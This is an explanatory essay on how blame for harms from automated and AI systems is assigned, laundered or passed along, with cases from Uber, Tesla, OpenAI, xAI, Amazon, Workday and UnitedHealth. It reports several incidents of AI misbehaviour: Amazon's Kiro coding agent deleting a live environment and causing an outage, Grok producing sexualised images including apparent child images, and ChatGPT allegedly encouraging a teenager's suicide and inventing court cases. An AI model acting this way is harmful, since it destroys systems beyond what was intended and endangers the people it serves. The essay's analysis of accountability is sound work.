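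But a known error rate makes harm easier to foresee. The triage vendor could not say which patients its tool would fail, but it could estimate how many, so its decision to sell the tool at that rate belongs on the list. An error that was once unavoidable also becomes negligent to leave in when better testing tools can catch it.

People can also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the harm but has no intent. Her fourth barrier, ownership without liability, means that software companies keep the benefits of owning a product but deny responsibility for its failures, often in terms that users accept with a click. Asking who gained reveals this. For example, a vendor that collects a fee for every patient but disclaims every error leaves others to bear the risk.

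### When misplaced blame becomes laundering

The hospital may have blamed the nurse simply because it investigated badly. Rubel and colleagues count a case as agency laundering only if it meets five conditions. One of their cases is the Houston school district, which in 2012 began a project to dismiss its least effective teachers. The district used EVAAS, a commercial system that rated teachers by their students' test results. In the first three years, between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective lost their jobs.

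| Condition for agency laundering | In Houston |
|---|---|
| An agent is morally responsible for some domain | The district was responsible for hiring, promoting and dismissing teachers |
| The agent ensures that a process, person or other entity has some causal responsibility in that domain | The district used EVAAS scores in its decisions |
| The agent ascribes morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, to what that entity does, openly or by implication | The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of student progress |
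| Through the previous two steps, the agent obscures the scope of its own causal responsibility | Talk of student progress hid the district's choice to dismiss teachers over results they might not control |
| Because of this, the agent fails to account adequately for events for which it is morally responsible | Teachers heard that they were ineffective, though the scores were poor evidence of that |

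The American Statistical Association had warned that most studies found teachers had only a small effect on such test scores, and that rankings based on them were unstable. Teachers could not check their scores because the method was proprietary. The district also refused to correct individual mistakes, because this meant paying for a new analysis of every teacher, which might have changed other teachers' scores. The teachers sued, and a federal court agreed that the district had violated their right to due process.

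Companies can shift blame onto a market as well as a machine. Uber, the ride-hailing company, told drivers when it expected "surge" fares, which it charges when passengers outnumber available cars. Drivers who responded increased the supply of cars, which made the higher fares less likely. Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, said of surge fares, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues call this laundering, because Uber had designed the system and its messages to drivers helped make the promised fares disappear. They do not apply the term to the app's reminders that a driver is close to an earnings goal, because Uber openly explained their purpose.

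Using an algorithm for a serious decision is not laundering in itself. A Wisconsin judge saw a commercial risk score before sentencing Eric Loomis, but also gave his own reasons for the sentence. The state's supreme court then required judges who use such scores to support their sentences with independent factors. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the judge's use of the score was not laundering. It would have been laundering if he had imposed the same sentence and written only that he agreed with the score.

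They admit that the judge may have come up with his reasons after the fact. An organisation could likewise escape the fifth condition by making up a plausible reason, so an investigator should give more weight to reasons recorded before the harm than to those offered afterwards.

In the triage case, the hospital is responsible for patients' safety and has made the nurse's check part of the process. If it calls that check a real safeguard and answers the patient's family only by pointing to the nurse, it meets all five conditions. The nurse becomes a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled. If the hospital instead explains who set the 20-second limit and why, it has given the account that laundering would have prevented, even if its reasons are bad.

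### Whether responsibility gaps exist

A trace may not identify anyone to blame. Rubel and colleagues recount Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that machines which change their own rules during use create a responsibility gap, because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions". His examples include a lift that adapts to its users and leaves an executive stranded, and a lung cancer diagnosis system that raises many false alarms.

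Trystan Goetze sets out the reasoning in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. If a system decides without human approval, nobody directly controls the decision, and if the system is opaque, nobody can predict the decision exactly. In a large organisation, each person's contribution may also be too small to justify much blame.

Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist or are common. A strong argument for this view is that people can control a system without controlling each output, by deciding what it may do, how to test it and when to withdraw it. Somebody could have measured the cancer system's false alarms before doctors relied on it, so using it without that measurement was a choice. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) makes a similar point about AI agents that delete data. People set the agents' permissions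 and authorised their use, so an incident report that mentions only "autonomous behavior" is incomplete.

This argument shows that somebody is responsible for deploying the system, but not that they deserve blame for every result. A vendor can test thoroughly, disclose what it finds and still sell a tool that injures someone. The disagreement is therefore partly about what responsibility means. Gaps in responsibility are possible if it means deserving blame, but they should be much rarer if it means having to explain a decision and help put things right.

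Goetze favours this second kind of responsibility. Parents apologise and clean up after their children without being to blame for everything the children do, and he thinks developers and deployers have a similar duty towards the people their systems affect. He accepts that the theory needs more detail. For instance, it does not settle how the triage vendor and the hospital should divide the cost of the patient's care.

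The philosopher John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps may be welcome when a choice is tragic, meaning that every option does serious wrong and whoever decides must live with it. If two patients need the last intensive-care bed, a system that applies an agreed rule could spare a doctor that burden. But the people who chose the rule and decided how many beds to fund should still be held responsible for those decisions. The triage case did not involve a tragic choice, because the hospital could have given the nurse more time.

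### Telling a gap from an excuse

Claiming a responsibility gap can itself be a form of laundering, as in Rubel and colleagues' example of the untested toy. The triage vendor could truthfully say that nobody knew its tool would fail this particular woman, but that would not explain why it kept quiet about the 8%.

Suppose instead that a rare combination of abbreviations in a patient's notes makes the tool fail once in a million cases. The vendor tested the tool on 50,000 past cases, which gave it only about a 5% chance of seeing the fault, and disclosed every error it found. The hospital ran its own trial, gave nurses three minutes per case and phoned patients afterwards. If a patient still came to harm, the trace might find no one who deserved blame, which would be a genuine gap in responsibility.

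An investigator can tell the two situations apart by asking what was unpredictable. If only the victim's identity or the moment of failure was unpredictable, there is no gap, because the company could have foreseen the kind of harm. The investigator can then check whether a reasonable test, a tighter limit or a person with enough time would have caught the problem.

A company that sold its tool as reliable and later defends it as unpredictable has to explain what it knew at the time of the sale. The company usually holds the logs and benefits from claiming that nobody could have foreseen the harm, so it should have to produce the evidence for that claim. An honest company can do this by opening its test records and design decisions to inspection.

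Even a genuine gap lasts only until the first accident, when the vendor learns about the abbreviations. If it keeps selling the tool without a fix or a warning and another patient suffers the same harm, it can no longer say that nobody could have known.

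## Blame placed on users and operators

The hospital that suspended its triage nurse blamed the person closest to the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in the nurse's position to a car's crumple zone, which folds up in a crash to protect the driver. The operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its builders' reputation. Elish argues that this can happen by accident as well as on purpose.

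### How a crumple zone forms

For blame to fall on the operator, the operator must first keep formal control of the system. US aviation rules, for example, make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, however much of the flight a computer handles. The operator then loses the information, skill or time needed to use that control, but is still the nearest person when the system fails.

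In 1979 a valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a key tank, and the available readings suggested that there was too much water. The operators therefore shut off the backup pumps, and part of the core melted. Within two weeks a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running.

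The pilots of Air France Flight 447 lacked flying skills that automation had given them little chance to practise. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones.

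Certification rules added to the problem by counting an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed under these rules.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests that a reviewer should be most suspicious of blame assigned in the first few days after an accident.

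These examples show how a crumple zone forms, but not how often one does. Elish accepts that the operators' mistakes contributed to the meltdown and the plane crash, and that automation has made flying much safer overall.

### Why a human in the loop can protect the firm

Organisations often answer worries about automated decisions by promising a "human in the loop", someone who approves the system's output or can override it. Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for such oversight and found little evidence that people can provide it. In the research he reviewed, people often deferred to a system's wrong advice, and when they overrode the system, they often made the result worse. He also argues that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and allow vendors and agencies to "shirk accountability".

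In *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, Green and Kak (2021) point out that many of these arrangements are contradictory. An organisation brings in an algorithm to make up for human weaknesses, then relies on humans to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

A more accurate system can make human review less effective, because people are worse at noticing failures that rarely happen. If the system is wrong once in 20 cases, a reviewer who handles 200 cases a day will see ten errors a day. If it is wrong once in 2,000, the reviewer will see one every ten working days and may have stopped looking.

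Human review that catches few errors can still save an AI vendor money. Suppose an unchecked system causes $1 million of harm a year, and its vendor has to pay for all of it. A human reviewer catches a tenth of the errors, which reduces the harm to $900,000. If the vendor can then blame the reviewer's employer for half of the remaining harm, it pays $450,000. The public is $100,000 better off, while the vendor saves $550,000.

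Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that its form of oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after public review and democratic approval. This would be slow, and voters can approve a bad system. But a company's board could adopt the evidence requirement immediately. The company could plant known errors among real cases, keep reviewers' workload normal and count how many of the errors they catch. If reviewers catch only two in 20, the company should not describe them as a safeguard.

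### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

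Uber had made the important choices months earlier. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber explained that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the change let it run more test cars. But the operator now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

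The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In simulations of 20 ways Herzberg might have moved, Volvo's braking prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber's own system braked less readily. When it detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second, without alerting the operator, in case of a false alarm. If it was then too late for hard braking to prevent the crash, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car only gently. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it discarded its record of an object's movements each time it reclassified the object.

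| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" and does not predict a collision |
| 1.2 | It recognises the emergency and begins its one-second wait |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The wait ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow gently |
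| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer away |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Vasquez's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward the spot where the NTSB said she had put the phone. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a different phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

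Vasquez therefore had more real control than the pilots or the nuclear operators. But Uber had good reason to expect that some operators would stop paying attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phone use and dismissed nine of them. It had cameras facing its operators but usually checked the footage only after someone reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash.

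The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, although "probable cause" is easy to mistake for a verdict.

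Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that the driver might face charges. The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the decision to another county. That county's chief prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but did not explain why (Polk, 2019). She returned the case for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver could have seen.

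Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Newsday (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and that a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that a crash was inevitable once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

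Polk may have been right about the law, since a poor safety culture is not necessarily a crime. Without her reasons, however, outsiders cannot tell whether she found the evidence too weak or thought no offence applied. The case also shows that a company can benefit from a crumple zone without blaming anyone itself, because here the police and prosecutors focused on the operator.

Uber's decision to remove the second operator connects the crash to the speed of development because it let the company test more cars at once, though the NTSB did not link the decision to pressure from a rival. The changes Uber made afterwards suggest that better protection had been possible. Nine months later it resumed testing with two people in each car, a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and radars on a new frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. It also removed the one-second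 wait. These measures are easier to recommend after a death, but Uber already knew how to test with two operators because it had done so before the crash.

### Four tests of fair blame

Operators and users are sometimes at fault, and a company that says so is not necessarily evading its own responsibility. Four tests help determine when the blame is fair.

| Test | Blaming the user is fairer if | What to check |
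|---|---|---|
| Clear warning | The user knew about the specific danger in time to act | The wording and timing of the warning, and any sales claims that contradicted it |
| Real alternative | The user had the time, skill and authority to act differently | Workload, training and permissions |
| Unforeseeable misuse | The company had no reason to expect this use | Earlier complaints, logs and test results |
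| No inviting design | The product did not encourage the mistake or make it easy | Default settings, product names and suggestions on the screen |

The first two tests mainly concern the user's fault, and the last two mainly concern the company's. The user and the company can both be at fault. Vasquez knew the phone rule and could have watched the road, but Uber could foresee inattention and had made it more dangerous.

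General disclaimers rarely pass the first test. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) criticises the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" for passing the work of checking to users. It cites a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. Users cannot tell from the disclaimer whether to expect errors in 1% of answers or in nearly half.

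### A distracted driver and a product called Autopilot

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot can steer and adjust a car's speed, but the driver has to stay alert. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

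Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault. He was distracted, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla's technology had failed and that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers about what it could do. McGee admitted he was wrong to be distracted and settled with the victims separately, according to Fortune (2025).

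In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including about $43 million as its share of the compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

In July 2026, several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla's appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies object to a legal duty to add safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punitive damages. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according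 to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

The size of the award may change even if Tesla remains liable. Tesla says a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensation, which would bring the total to about $172 million, according to IEN's *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million in Autopilot Crash Case*. The victims' lawyers say the cap is a multiple of all the compensation, including McGee's share, and that the full award therefore stands.

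McGee's 67% share of the fault has already reduced the compensation Tesla owes. Whether Tesla also deserves punishment depends on its own conduct, such as whether it knowingly oversold the system. On the warning test, Tesla's messages conflicted. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said in 2015 that an early version of the system was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", while insisting that drivers keep their hands on the wheel. A driver who heard both could reasonably think the instruction was a formality. But McGee did not need a perfect warning to know not to search the floor for his phone while driving at 62 mph.

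### A teenager who broke the terms of use

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. In its answer to the lawsuit that November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed, among other things, his "misuse" of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

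OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. No court had ruled on either account when OpenAI filed its answer.

OpenAI's point about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts concerns causation, and it matters a great deal to the legal case if he would probably have died anyway. Its point about its terms is a much weaker argument about blame. A rule against discussing self-harm cannot protect a suicidal teenager, because the people most likely to break it are those who most need protection. OpenAI could also foresee the problem. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and the company acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards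 could become less reliable in long conversations.

The Raines also accuse OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o, the model their son used. OpenAI compressed the model's checks for catastrophic risks into one week. Those checks covered other dangers, so more time for them would not necessarily have helped him. It is more relevant whether OpenAI tested, before release, how the model responded to a distressed user over weeks of conversation, and what the company did with the results.

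### Users who asked Grok for sexualised images

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. Some of the pictures were of children. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

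Musk, who owns xAI, warned in early January 2026 that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He later said that Grok refused illegal requests and that any exceptions came from "adversarial hacking", which the company would fix. Many of the users who made such content deserve blame, because they knew what they were asking for and could have chosen not to ask. Punishing them may also deter others.

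But xAI fails the third and fourth tests. People had used AI to make fake nude images for years, so the company could expect such requests. Grok let anyone make one by replying to a stranger's photograph. Grok also created the image, whereas an uploader must already have it. On 9 January xAI limited image-making on X to paying customers, and several days later it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. These restrictions show that the company could reduce the harm without relying on users to behave well. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations the same month.

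### Amazon's "user error"

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had been involved in a 13-hour outage the previous December. Engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let Kiro make changes to a live system, and it decided to delete the system's environment and rebuild it. The outage affected a tool that customers in part of China used for tracking their spending.

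Amazon called this "user error, not AI error". It said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for approval by default, and that the same mistake could have happened with any software tool or by hand. Some employees disagreed. One told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without stepping in, and that the resulting outages were small but "entirely foreseeable".

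Amazon's explanation may be technically correct, since the engineer had too much access and an agent with less access could not have deleted the environment. But the user was Amazon's own employee, working with permissions that Amazon controlled. The company had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. After the outage, it began requiring a second person to review access to live systems, which suggests that its procedures were at fault as well as the engineer's choices.

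Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to blame a careless user rather than an unreliable product. Elish describes a similar pattern, in which blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. An investigator could test Amazon's explanation by asking whether a human engineer with the same permissions would have deleted the whole environment to fix the same fault. If not, the agent's judgement contributed to the outage as well as its permissions.

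### A lawyer who files invented cases

Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT in 2023 to research a client's injury claim against the airline Avianca. His firm filed a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When Avianca's lawyers could not find them, the judge ordered the firm to produce copies, and the firm submitted text that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using AI for help, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

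The first two tests count against Schwartz. ChatGPT's opening screen displayed a warning that it might produce incorrect information. He said he had not realised that it could invent cases, but as a lawyer he already had a duty to check them. He also had a real alternative, because he had weeks to look up six decisions in a legal database, which might take an hour. The triage nurse, by contrast, had 20 seconds and could not see how often her tool was wrong.

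OpenAI does less well on the other two tests. It knew that its model made things up, and ChatGPT presented the false cases in the same confident style as real ones. This is a reason to expect better design from OpenAI, but it hardly reduces Schwartz's fault, because his client and the court relied on him to check his sources. Maitra and colleagues, who generally object to blaming individual users, agree that courts have rightly punished lawyers for such filings.

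The case against him is strongest for what he did after Avianca's lawyers reported that the cases did not seem to exist. He had at first trusted a new tool too much, but by then he knew the specific danger and still relied on ChatGPT to confirm its own output.

The same mistake would deserve less blame in other circumstances. Someone facing eviction next week without a lawyer or access to a legal database might not know how to check a citation. If a vendor had sold Schwartz a legal research tool and promised that it never invented cases, the vendor would share the blame for the first filing, though Schwartz would still be responsible for the second.

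## Blame passed between developers, vendors and customers

A vendor whose legal research tool cites cases that don't exist could blame the developer of the underlying model, and the developer could blame the vendor for how it used the model. Both might be partly right, because companies now build AI products largely from parts that other companies make and run, so several companies shape the result without any one of them controlling all of it.

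### How a product is put together

A business that wants to add AI to its product usually rents it. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes the typical arrangement, in which the business's software sends data to a provider, whose model processes it on machines the provider controls and returns the result over the internet. The provider may rent those machines from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which may also host the business's own product. Some firms repackage what they rent. One sold universities exam-monitoring software built on Amazon's facial recognition, so a student with a complaint might be three companies away from the people who trained the model.

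Faults pass from developers to vendors and customers. If a facial recognition model works badly for some groups of people, so does every product built on it. Models that work well separately can also be less reliable in combination. Suppose a product needs three models to be right, each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The product is right only about 86% of the time, though each supplier can truthfully report 95% accuracy.

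Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see. A company knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but little beyond that. As a result, often no company can assess the risk, because none knows enough about both the model and its use.

A company is still responsible for the part it controlled, and providers keep more control than they sometimes admit. A large provider needs each customer far less than the customer needs it, so it can offer take-it-or-leave-it terms and change or withdraw the service at will. In contracts under European data protection law, providers usually describe themselves as "processors" acting only on a customer's instructions, even when they use the data for their own purposes. The EU's highest court has repeatedly held that the facts outweigh the contract. Anyone tracing who controlled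 a harm should likewise give the facts more weight than contractual labels.

### Harm as someone else's module

Engineers divide large programs into modules, self-contained parts that one person can build without knowing how the others work. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* and found that many divided responsibility for harm in the same way. They accepted that AI could hurt people but thought someone earlier or later in the supply chain should prevent it.

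A researcher working on general methods compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer later turns the pipe into gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun," he said. A technical lead at a virtual reality company, who worked closer to users, was glad that programme managers kept him away from customers. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation expected the client who deployed the system to deal with bias. Widder and Nafus thought the engineer was stating what he took to be a fact, rather than making excuses. If so, a harm can go unaddressed even when nobody is trying to avoid blame.

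Some engineers did act when they could see who might be hurt. One looked through a client's videos of garment workers and realised the system her team was building would record the workers' breaks during 15-hour shifts. The team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. But others said knowing each customer would become impossible as their companies grew.

Widder and Nafus found participants partly through existing contacts, and only one was a woman, so the interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* notes that researchers have documented relatively little about how the companies in these chains relate to one another. The interviews do explain why a checklist can fail. An engineer may fill in a checklist about harms she considers another team's responsibility without changing anything.

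### What the contracts do

Contracts determine which company pays for harm when no single company controls the whole system. The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 contain most of the usual clauses for assigning that liability.

| Term | What it does | Who bears more of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | The developer supplies the service "as is" and does not promise that its output is accurate | The customer |
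| Liability cap | The customer can generally recover no more than it paid in the previous 12 months | The customer |
| Duty to check | Anthropic's customers must judge whether the output suits their purpose and warn their own users to check facts | The customer and its users |
| Use restriction | For consumer advice or decisions in fields such as health, insurance and employment, Anthropic requires review by a qualified professional | The customer |
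| Customer's indemnity | The customer pays for claims that arise from its data or from breaking the rules on use | The customer |
| Copyright indemnity | The developer defends paying customers against claims that the output infringes copyright, and pays any damages | The developer |

A cap can leave the developer with almost none of the loss. Suppose the vendor of the clinic assistant pays a developer $60,000 a year, and a fault in the model costs the vendor $5 million in compensation. Under the cap, the vendor could recover about 1% of that. The cap doesn't apply to the injured patients, but they may find it hard to prove that the model was at fault.

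The copyright indemnity moves risk the other way, from the customer to the developer. This is reasonable because the developer chose the training data and can build filters that stop the model from copying it, while the customer can't inspect the model. OpenAI's indemnity excludes customers who switched off its filters or should have known that the output infringed, so each side is responsible for what it can control. Microsoft has offered a similar indemnity, with similar conditions, since 2023. These promises also help sell the products to companies that worry about lawsuits.

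Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives customers the same general protection against wrong medical doses or biased hiring. They can fairly argue that such harms depend on how the customer uses the model. But some of these harms come from faults in the model that no customer could find, and the developer pays little for them.

A use restriction can prevent harm if the developer enforces it, but if no one checks whether customers comply, it mainly lets the developer blame them. Anyone assessing a restriction should ask whether the developer has ever suspended a customer for skipping a required review. Statutes and insurance policies may also change who finally pays for the harm.

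### When passing responsibility on makes sense

Passing responsibility to another party is efficient if that party can see the risk and reduce it more cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider" in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The party also needs a reason to act, which it has if it must pay for the harm and can afford to.

Suppose 200 employers use the same recruitment software, and a hidden bias causes $50,000 of harm a year at each, or $10 million in total. The vendor could remove the bias for $1 million, or each employer could spend $20,000 on its own checks and prevent 60% of the harm. If the contract makes the employers responsible, they will spend $4 million on checks and $4 million of harm will remain. The total of $8 million is $7 million more than it would cost the vendor to remove the bias.

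Suppose one employer sets the software to reject anyone with a gap in their career. That employer should be responsible, because it can see the rule and easily change it, while the vendor may not know the rule exists.

In the first case, the employers could each pay the vendor $5,000 to remove the bias, but only if they knew about it. An efficient transfer therefore depends on what the vendor tells them.

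| What the vendor must hand over | What the customer can do with it | Sign that the transfer has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates for the customer's kind of case, broken down by group | Decide whether to buy, and where to add checks | The vendor gives only one overall accuracy figure |
| Known faults and tests it did not run | Run the missing tests or avoid the affected uses | The customer learns of a fault from an accident |
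| The outside models and services it relies on, with notice of changes | Test again after an update | The product's behaviour changes without warning |
| Logs, and permission to test the product and publish the results | Find errors in its own data | The contract forbids testing, or the vendor calls the method secret |
| Control over settings and a way to stop the system | Act on what it finds | The customer has a duty to check but can't change anything |
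| Reports of incidents at other customers | Fix a fault before it causes harm locally | Every customer discovers the same fault separately |

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a supplier may never provide such information. It may keep the information confidential, may not know that it has created a risk, or may have built a part that becomes dangerous only in combination with another company's. A contract can require a supplier to disclose what it already knows. The other two problems require someone to test the finished product, and the contract should name who does the testing and who pays for it.

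A customer that knowingly takes on a risk will usually want a discount or more control in return. If it got neither, it may not have understood what it was accepting.

### Mobley v. Workday

Many employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He says the algorithm blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him, as Hale (2026) reported in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*.

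Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could still be liable as an agent of employers that had handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants. She contrasted this with selling a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to sort candidates but which does not recommend or reject anyone. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim.

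In June 2026 Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called this "odd" because it would seem to expose the California company to the laws of every other state instead, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. She refused to dismiss the claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). These rulings establish that a vendor may have to answer for its part in customers' hiring decisions, but not that Workday's software discriminated.

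The test for efficient transfer suggests dividing responsibility between employers and the vendor. An employer that sets an unfair requirement can see and change it. But if 100 employers each reject the same applicant once, none can tell that anything is wrong, while a vendor with access to all the results could spot a pattern. If Workday were held liable as an agent, the employers would still be responsible for choosing the software and acting on its recommendations.

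### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealthcare sells private health plans under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Its sister company naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and forecasts how many days of care the patient will need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

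His estate and others sued in November 2023, alleging that the insurer had let the algorithm override doctors. The company says nH Predict only supports physicians' decisions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. That position makes clinicians responsible, so it matters how freely they could disagree with the algorithm. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

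The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals and that only 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. These figures do not support the common claim that the tool has a 90% error rate. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 18 reversals reveal little about the other 9,980 denials. With so few appeals, an insurer that wrongly denies care will rarely have to pay for it.

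The insurer's policy documents told patients that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made the decisions. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let the patients' lawsuit continue on claims that the company had broken this contractual promise, though federal Medicare law blocked their other claims. The company now has to defend with evidence its statement that clinicians decide.

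The company holds most of that evidence. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered it to produce documents, and granted six of the patients' seven categories of requests in whole or in part, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The most useful records would show how often clinicians departed from the forecast and what happened to those who did.

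The patients also want part of their premiums back, because they say they paid for a clinical review they never received. On 1 September 2026 the court let the insurer add the defence that such damages would interfere with prices filed with regulators. It also moved one deadline and told both sides to propose new dates for others, according to the *Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). Under the schedule set in May, the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027. No court has decided whether the algorithm replaced the clinicians.

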